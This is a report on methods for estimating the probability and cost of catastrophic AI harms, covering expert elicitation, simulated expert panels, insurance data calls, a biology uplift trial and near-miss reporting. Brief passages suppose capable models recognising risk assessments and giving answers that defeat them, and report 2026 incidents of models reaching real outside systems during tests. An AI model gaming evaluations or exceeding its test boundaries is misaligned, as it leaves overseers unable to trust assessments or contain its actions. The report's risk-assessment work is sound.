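Calibration questions test whether experts know how uncertain they should be. Suppose an expert gives ranges for 20 known quantities, such as last year's count of reported ransomware attacks, and claims 90% confidence in each range. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident, and the facilitator can give that expert's other answers less weight. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that also rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range can contain the true value without being informative.

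The repeated rounds come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to the most senior person in the group. In a classic Delphi study, the rounds continue until the answers converge. SaferAI's modellers used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the experts use the discussion phase to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

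Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to contribute estimates to their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The model had ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. Trained forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

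Even this careful process produced some odd answers. One expert's estimate was only a third of the starting value for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for all five capability levels. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as perhaps they should if they know that others disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some of the outliers were about as confident as everyone else. This check doesn't replace calibration questions, because the whole group could be wrong.

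Calibration questions can show that an expert judges today's ransomware well, but not that the expert can judge what criminals would do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Pooling the answers

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic average is

(0.01 + 0.000001) / 2 ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200

and the geometric average is

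√(0.01 × 0.000001) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The two answers differ by a factor of 50, although both come from the same expert estimates. If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in 1,000, whether the AI system passed would depend on the choice of average.

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 316,000 |
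| One expert at 1 in 100, nine at 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 400,000 |

The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic average. Using this average makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, because there is then a one-in-two chance that the risk is 1 in 100. The geometric average makes more sense if all the experts are making rough measurements of the same thing and tend to be wrong by a multiple, but a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. Guidance should set the method before anyone sees the estimates, or a company could pick whichever average suits it.

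The best combined forecast sometimes lies outside the range of the individual ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell a president that an operation has a 70% chance of success. The president should also believe 70% if the advisers have all read the same report, but should be more confident than any of them if each has different information. Tetlock found that "extremizing" group forecasts (moving them further from 50%) made them more accurate in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. For an unlikely event, extremizing lowers the estimate, for example from 20% to 10% or less.

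Extremizing, which moves a combined forecast further from 50%, would be risky for catastrophes. Suppose two experts with entirely separate evidence each put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%. If both would have said 50% before seeing their evidence, each has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined probability is about 1 in 10,000. If both would have said one in a million, each has found strong evidence for it, and the combined probability is about 99%. An analyst who has only the two final answers can't tell which case applies. In practice, experts on AI risk have read many of the same papers, so there is less reason to extremize.

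### Specialists and forecasters

The best-known comparison of AI specialists with trained forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Of its roughly 170 participants, half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in short-term forecasting tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then debated with others of the same type, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. The forecasts covered 59 questions about long-run risks.

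The median superforecaster in a forecasting tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, a figure that Lohn (2026) cites in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures show what participants thought then and are not a guide to the risk now.

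In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute compared a group concerned about AI, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, with a group of sceptics, which put it at 0.1%. According to Lohn, the concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. More data on current AI systems would not settle the disagreement over such arguments, because it is about what counts as evidence.

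Specialists also disagree with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In its survey, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. Reading that research might make them more worried, but the survey can't show this because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject.

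These disputes are about extinction over most of a century, which is much harder to judge than one step of a cyberattack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought specialists gave the most valid answers to the narrower questions in a risk model. But they noted that few people understand both AI and a field such as industrial control systems, and considered forecasters a possible partial substitute. It is still unclear whether a generalist can estimate how much a model helps with a particular step of an attack. An assessor could combine the two groups by having specialists make the estimates and forecasters run the sessions, as Murray and colleagues did.

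### Language models as simulated experts

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz tested a cheaper replacement, in which five copies of a language model play experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy mediates and summarises their arguments between rounds.

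Nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on quantities with known answers. They took AI systems' scores on three sets of hacking tests, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tests, the panels lost most of their accuracy, which shows that they had been using knowledge about those systems as well as patterns in the scores.

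These results support using simulated experts to fill gaps between known cases, but they are weaker evidence for using them to assess the next frontier model. In one set of tests, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, as a new frontier model often is.

Comparisons between simulated and human experts gave mixed results. In one study, experts estimated a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware with the help of AI systems of different ability. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.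 The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

One disagreement came from the wording of the question. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, rewrote the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6% of the human median. A facilitator could use a simulated panel to find unclear questions before paying human experts to answer them.

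Simulated panels are also poor at showing uncertainty. The simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true test score in 39% to 80% of cases. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and an assessor who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident.

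Using AI to judge AI also risks circularity, Jackson and colleagues warn, because the simulated experts come from the same kinds of system as the one under assessment. If a gap in the training data leads models to underestimate a certain attack, every simulated expert could miss it. More capable models might also recognise a risk assessment and give answers that defeat its purpose. Using another company's model would only partly help, since companies train on much of the same text. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a machine's estimate, even an accurate one. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight. Simulated experts could reasonably handle first drafts and frequent updates, with human experts providing the few estimates that determine whether a system is over a limit.

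### The dispute over using these numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A trustworthy probability normally comes from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. They see neither for extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. They also argue that good forecasting records don't make these estimates reliable, because forecasters earn them on much more common events.

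A record in which none of the assessed events happened is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and that outcome would do little to distinguish a forecaster who said 1% each time from one who said 0.01%.

A common reply is that officials can't avoid making a judgement about probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a disaster that costs $100 billion. On cost alone, it is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. A regulator who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance is lower, even if nobody writes down a number. This doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance well, but poor estimates may still be useful. If every expert's figure is above 1 in 10,000, their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. Narayanan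 and Kapoor themselves prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are useful because they make disagreements easier to find. This is a good reason to publish estimates for each step of an attack, where evidence might change someone's mind, but a weaker reason to publish a single probability of human extinction.

The criticism is strongest for extinction and weaker for the smaller catastrophes that California's law covers. Cyberattacks have already caused more than $1 billion in damage, and many of the steps in an attack happen often enough to count, so experts can base their estimates of those steps on data and check them against later events. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still largely applies to disasters without any precedent, such as losing control of an AI system.

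### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks part of the trouble is that experts have to use one number for two kinds of uncertainty, randomness (such as which face of a die will come up) and ignorance (such as not knowing what is on the faces).

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. Lohn uses "Belief" for the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which is 1/6 because only one of the six sides definitely has one. The three unseen sides might have stars too, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is the share of the die that hasn't been seen.

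To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts with the same evidence for a catastrophe can then give very different probabilities. Lohn constructs the following figures to match the 0.1% and 25% from the follow-up study:

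| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this invented case, the two agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed on both, but nobody can tell from their probabilities alone. The brief therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

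These questions take little effort to ask, but combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If they assign the rest to "don't know", the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they assign the rest to "no catastrophe", one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results and that no rule is best in every case.

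The formula for probability, C divided by C + N, also assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part, just as the estimate of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides of the die have the same share of stars as the visible ones. A regulator who learns that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% still has to decide whether to allow a release. But those two figures, unlike "25%" alone, show that the next step should be to look for evidence.

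### Scenario writers and underwriters

All of these techniques need someone to ask about a particular disaster, but the list of possible AI disasters is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated procedure, which they call "dark speculation", to both extend the list and estimate the risks.

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
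2. Underwriters, who decide which risks insurers take on and at what price, estimate the chance of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a total, publishes it with the scenario, and starts again.

In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars on a winter morning. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. This detail gives underwriters a specific event to price and shows where someone could intervene, for example by checking laboratories after a suspicious request to the model. Decision-makers could then compare the estimated loss with and without that safeguard.

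Carpenter and colleagues want to keep writers and underwriters apart, because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing may come to think it likely. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can be more sceptical, but the separation works only if they are. In the version of the model where underwriters share the writers' fears, the procedure can wrongly push the total over a regulator's limit.

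The formal model describes, for each kind of risk, a running balance X that falls when losses occur:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The first term is a steady trend, the second is small random movement, and the sum in brackets is the total loss from the simple insurance model. The procedure omits the first two terms by design. If disasters of a given kind happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The agency adds up these losses for every kind of disaster that people have observed or imagined.

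Suppose underwriters think that one kind of imagined disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion. It would add $200 million a year to the total expected loss. If an analyst who relies on history has a 25% chance of noticing this risk, the analyst's estimate will be too low by $150 million a year on average. The general formula for this shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance of noticing the risk, λ is the expected number of such disasters a year and ξ is the cost of each.

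Carpenter and colleagues prove that people who leave out imagined disasters get a smaller total than people who include them, which follows almost directly from the setup of their model. The smaller total is "too low" only in comparison with the underwriters' figures. Concluding that the larger total is closer to the truth also requires assuming that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues do assume this for losses, while allowing for random errors, but there are no past disasters to check the assumption against.

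Carpenter and colleagues also assume in their model that disasters arrive independently at a steady rate, that nobody forgets a scenario, and that the average loss is finite. They acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new software flaw, and that a power failure could set off a financial crisis. They also warn that publishing scenarios could give ideas to attackers, or lead a hostile AI system to choose harms that nobody had described.

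It is also hard to decide how much detail a scenario should have. A nerve agent attack on exactly 20 subway cars on a particular morning is almost impossible, while an attack on some city's transport with some poison is much more likely. Underwriters need the detailed description to estimate the loss and the broader one to estimate the probability. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough but do not settle the question. Guidance based on their procedure would need to specify which wider class of events each scenario represents.

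### The terrorism-insurance data call

The US Treasury already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. Insurers pay claims up to a deductible, and the government pays most of any extreme losses beyond that. If total losses stay below a level set by law, the government must recover much or all of what it paid through charges on later premiums.

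The Treasury began an annual "data call" in 2016 and in 2017 made it compulsory for all but the smallest insurers. Each year its Federal Insurance Office publishes a detailed scenario, and insurers calculate what it would cost them. An outside organisation collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury without company names. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) put the response rate at 90% or more and cite an estimate that more than 700 insurers took part in 2017.

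In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, malware disables a large cloud computing provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected. Insurers estimate their total losses, then work out whether these exceed their deductibles and how much the government would have to pay. In an earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation led to estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

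In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the US government set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. Existing AI war games don't routinely end with hundreds of companies calculating the damage. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Repeating the exercise would also build skills and working relationships that a single study can't.

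One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack, or could set off others in different countries. The three authors reply that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a bioweapon or a large cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI. They add that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and a market for it now exists. That is reasonable evidence that the exercise can be useful to insurers, but it doesn't show that the loss estimates are accurate, because the attacks in the scenarios haven't happened.

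### Do loss estimates say anything about likelihood?

Under the data call, insurers must assume that the attack has happened, so they estimate the consequence C in the formula that Baum recommended to NIST, not the probability P. A $240 billion disaster adds $240 million a year to expected losses if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but only $240,000 if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000. An insurer would give the Treasury the same loss estimate in both cases. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in *Dark Speculation* that the exercise asks mainly for losses, so the Treasury's version provides no working model for the second half of their procedure.

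This weakens one of the arguments for copying it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. They can do that only if someone asks them how likely each scenario is. An exercise that published only losses could instead increase those fears, since newspapers would report losses of billions of dollars without saying how likely they were.

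The loss figures also omit some of the harm to society, because they include only what insurers would pay. In a scenario about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, for example, the Treasury told insurers to assume that workers' compensation losses were limited to medical expenses. California's definition of catastrophe, by contrast, counts deaths and serious injuries whether or not the victims have insurance.

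Insurance prices contain more information about likelihood. If an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against a certain disaster for $2 million a year, it presumably expects to pay out in full less than once in 500 years, since the premium also has to cover its expenses. But a government guarantee makes the price less informative, because insurers that expect the Treasury to pay for the worst cases have less reason to work out how often those cases will happen.

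An AI version could ask insurers to estimate the loss from each scenario, as they do now. It could ask a separate panel of underwriters and specialists, tested with calibration questions, to estimate the yearly chance of the wider class of events. The agency could also ask insurers what they would charge for cover without a government guarantee. Even without the panel's estimate or the insurers' prices, a loss estimate would help officials decide on safeguards, because they need one to work out how likely a disaster must be before a safeguard is worth its cost.

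## How can a method be checked before any catastrophe has happened?

Hydrologists can test a flood model against flood records. If the model predicts that a river will rise above a certain level once every ten years, a century of records should contain about ten such floods, and thirty would show that the model is wrong. A model of AI catastrophes can't be tested this way because no such record exists, and a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for or against it.

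Jackson and colleagues, reporting on the 2026 workshop, explain that assessors can validate a risk model only by comparing it with outcomes, which the model is meant to help prevent. The workshop did not resolve this dilemma, but participants suggested partial checks, such as testing whether the model is internally consistent and comparing parts of it with real events.

### Sensitivity analysis and rival models

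In a sensitivity analysis, an assessor changes one input at a time across its plausible range and recalculates the result. In the invented ransomware example, fifty groups with AI each make three attempts a year and together cause $67.5 million of damage. Suppose experts think the chance of getting into a network is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the chance of then locking the files is between 0.1 and 0.5. Total damage ranges from $56 million to $79 million when the assessor varies the chance of getting in, and from $22.5 million to $112.5 million when the assessor varies the chance of locking the files. An assessor with money for one more experiment should therefore test the file-locking step.

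The same exercise shows whether the uncertainty matters for a decision. If the limit is $150 million a year, the total stays below it even with both inputs at the top of their ranges. If the limit is $75 million, whether the total stays below it depends on which estimates the assessor chooses, and a reader could not tell this from a single figure.

When several inputs change together, Shapley values divide the effect among them. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts from two to three and the chance of locking the files from 0.2 to 0.3, and changes nothing else. Damage rises from $20 million to $45 million. Whichever change the assessor makes first adds $10 million and the other adds $15 million, so averaged over both orders, each accounts for $12.5 million. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A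 stable ranking means that the model is coherent, but it can still be wrong. For example, if the assessor forgot that criminals can bribe an employee, changing the other inputs won't reveal the omission.

A second team, working separately, might think to include the employee. If one team estimates yearly damage of $40 million and the other $400 million, a regulator with a limit of $100 million can't yet tell whether the damage would exceed it, but can look for the assumption that explains the difference.

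Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they used the same benchmark scores or interviewed the same experts. It is also unclear how to combine the teams' results. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted more accurately, and Jackson and colleagues mention this as a possible approach for AI. But no model has a record of good predictions about catastrophes, so someone would have to choose the weights by judgement.

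### Backtesting on smaller harms

Ransomware attacks, fraud and data theft happen often enough that assessors can count them. An assessor can backtest a risk model by giving it only the information available up to a certain date and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

If a model predicts 13.5 successful attacks a year and attacks happen independently, the real count should fall between 7 and 21 in about 96% of years. A count of 40 would be strong evidence against the model. A count of 12 would fit the model, but it would also fit one that predicted 10, so the assessor would need data from several years or several kinds of attack to tell them apart. Modellers who already know the result may adjust their assumptions until the model fits. They can avoid this by publishing predictions for the coming year.

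The records are poor. Workshop participants said that sources differ widely on damage, which makes backtesting difficult even where data exist. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether attackers used AI, and developers may publicise their successes more than their failures. As criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see, attacks carried out without AI will also become harder to identify. An assessor could then check the predicted total, but not the share that AI caused.

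A method's good fit to data on small harms may be little evidence that it predicts large ones well. Suppose two models both predict that 99 attacks in 100 cost about $1 million, but one predicts that the remaining attack costs $10 million and the other predicts $10 billion. A record of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare, more expensive attacks. Both models would then fit the record equally well, even though their estimates of the average loss differ by a factor of more than 90.

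### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test one step of a risk model by experiment, without waiting for attacks. Many models of biological attacks include a step in which someone with little training uses AI to learn laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of that step.

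Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The five tasks represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

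The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate predicted by experts and forecasters | 27% | 12% |

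Chance could easily have produced the difference on the main measure. But the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

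Few people finished the central tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with such low success rates, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. The results count against a risk model in which AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but not against one that assumes a factor of 1.5 or 2.

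The trial also tested expert elicitation. The forecast of a 27% success rate for the AI group was far too high. But the two forecasts together implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty. The experts and forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial can't show whether they were wrong about how much AI helps.

Several limits affect how assessors can use the result. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Most participants were undergraduates, while a real attacker might have more skill, more time or better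 tools.

Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing such a result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The order matters because an estimate from a model that already contains the trial data will agree with the trial's result.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses since 1979. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC learn more from events at working plants, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the need obvious. The NRC's programme looks for "precursors", events that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong.

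The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plants must report certain failures by law. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports, and analysts study the rest using a risk model of the plant. They change the model to match what happened and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. It counts as a "significant" precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

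In 1996, a transformer failure during a storm cut the outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant. A circuit breaker on an emergency generator then failed to close, leaving part of the safety equipment without power until operators closed the breaker almost two and a half hours later. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged, but the NRC estimated that the event had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core.

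The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical event tree for the power company. If an intruder gets past the staff but the barrier holds, the analyst treats the staff's failure as certain and gives the barrier its usual 20% chance of failing. With a 10% chance that a power cut then lasts more than a day, this near miss had a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of becoming a long power cut.

Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first results. Analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, which implied one case of severe core damage every 435 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, the same process gave one every 6,250 years. Sattison attributes the lower rate to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures, but warns against inferring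 longer-term trends, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

A few events can account for most of the total risk. In the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors made up about 65% of it, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A count of near misses that ignores their seriousness would therefore be misleading.

The NRC has described the programme as "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that its risk models rank highest. The check is partial because analysts use those same models to work out how close each event came to disaster. Real events show how often equipment fails and whether the models have left out a way for things to go wrong. They can't confirm the probabilities of the further failures needed for a disaster, because those failures did not happen. Analysts once compared the yearly total with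 the accident rates that the models predicted, but NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) omits the comparison because it was "widely deemed to be inappropriate".

### What four near misses would imply

Suppose AI developers report four near misses in a year, and assessors judge that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The implied rate is

4 × 0.001 = 0.004 a year

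or one catastrophe in 250 years. If the assessors judge the chance to be 1 in 100 instead, the rate is 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years. The reported events are the same in both cases.

The yearly rate of near misses is uncertain too. If near misses happen independently, a year with four of them is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2 a year.

| Near misses a year | Each had a 1 in 1,000 chance | Each had a 1 in 100 chance |
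|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (low end) | 0.0011 | 0.011 |
| 4 (reported) | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 10.2 (high end) | 0.0102 | 0.102 |

Correcting for incomplete reporting would raise all of these figures. If companies reported only one near miss in five, the first estimate would rise to 0.02 a year.

By comparison, four years without a catastrophe could rule out only rates above 0.75 a year. Almost all of the extra precision in the figure of 0.004 comes from the judgement that each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. To confirm that judgement by counting, assessors would need about 3,000 similar near misses without a catastrophe. They could instead estimate the chance from the failure rates of the safeguards that were still in place. If there were three and each fails one time in ten, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Testers can measure a one-in-ten failure rate with a few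 hundred trials, but multiplying the rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

### What the 2026 incidents could contribute

In summer 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real outside computer systems during tests. Incidents like these show that a step in a risk model can happen. An assessor who had not considered accidents during testing would have to add that route to the model.

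To turn incidents into a rate, developers would also have to publish how many comparable tests they ran, because four incidents in 100 test runs is a far higher rate than four in a million. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and so may look more dangerous. Once a developer fixes the cause of an incident, the old rate no longer applies to its new tests.

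The hardest part would be judging how close each incident came to a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts have a model of each plant, with a list of the safeguards that remained. No such model exists for a frontier AI system operating freely on the internet. An assessor would first have to decide which catastrophe the incident might have led to, and then whether a safeguard stopped it, a person noticed in time, or the AI was doing something that could not have hurt many people. Two careful assessors might disagree by a factor of 1,000. For now, these incidents are more useful for finding missing steps and weak safeguards than for calculating the yearly chance of mass deaths.

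### Collecting incidents and near misses

The existing public databases were not designed for this calculation. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them as of May 2024. AIAAIC, which also covers controversies about AI, had 905 entries, and the AI Incident Database had 657. Anyone could submit a report to either, but nobody had an incentive to. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harms", but according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), it collects incidents that have appeared in the news. Journalists rarely hear about an accident that a company prevented.

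Incident databases differ widely in coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. In 8.4% of the cases, the reports were too vague to be assigned to one of the study's main categories of harm. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) says that databases also use different definitions, so merging them would not solve the problem.

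Many proposals take aviation as their model. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator. Pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, NASA removes their names, and those who report get limited protection from penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example of using confidentiality to encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar argument about the EU AI Act, which is that Europe should separate incident reporting from legal liability and set up independent investigators. According to this argument, without that separation companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

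The most detailed American plan is in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Its author, Gregory Allen, was formerly an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen proposes a database at NIST with two tracks:

- a voluntary track, which NIST could set up without new legislation, would give companies anonymity and some legal protection in return for reports of routine incidents;
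- a compulsory track, which would probably need an act of Congress, would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, with a deadline for reporting and protection from disclosure in lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

Allen mainly wants to give insurers the data they need to price AI risks. Others support the idea. In July 2026, 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations recommended an anonymous NIST database, and Illinois passed a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

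Allen expects the voluntary track to let insurers estimate how often incidents happen. Aviation's experience alone doesn't support that expectation. The number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to file them as well as how many incidents occur, and calculating a rate also requires a measure of how much people use AI. The NRC can calculate rates because reporting is compulsory and it keeps inspectors at every plant, which makes compliance "virtually absolute", in Sattison's words. Compulsory reporting would be better for measuring how common failures are, though a voluntary database would be better for revealing new kinds.

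Allen also argues that AI incidents need less secrecy than software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is true of most routine incidents, but much less so of a report explaining how someone got past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Access to reports of the near misses that matter most for catastrophic risk may therefore need to be restricted, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for detailed attack scenarios.

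Workshop participants wanted a trusted body outside both government and industry to receive such reports. They cited the ASRS, although NASA, which runs it, is a government agency. However, NASA has no power to punish airlines, and NIST has no such power over AI companies either.

Any of these systems could still leave out near misses if its rules covered only actual harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a separate test for whether official reporting arrangements explicitly include near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. For a precursor calculation, each report would also have to state which safeguards failed, which held and how many similar uses caused no problems.

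### Revising on new evidence

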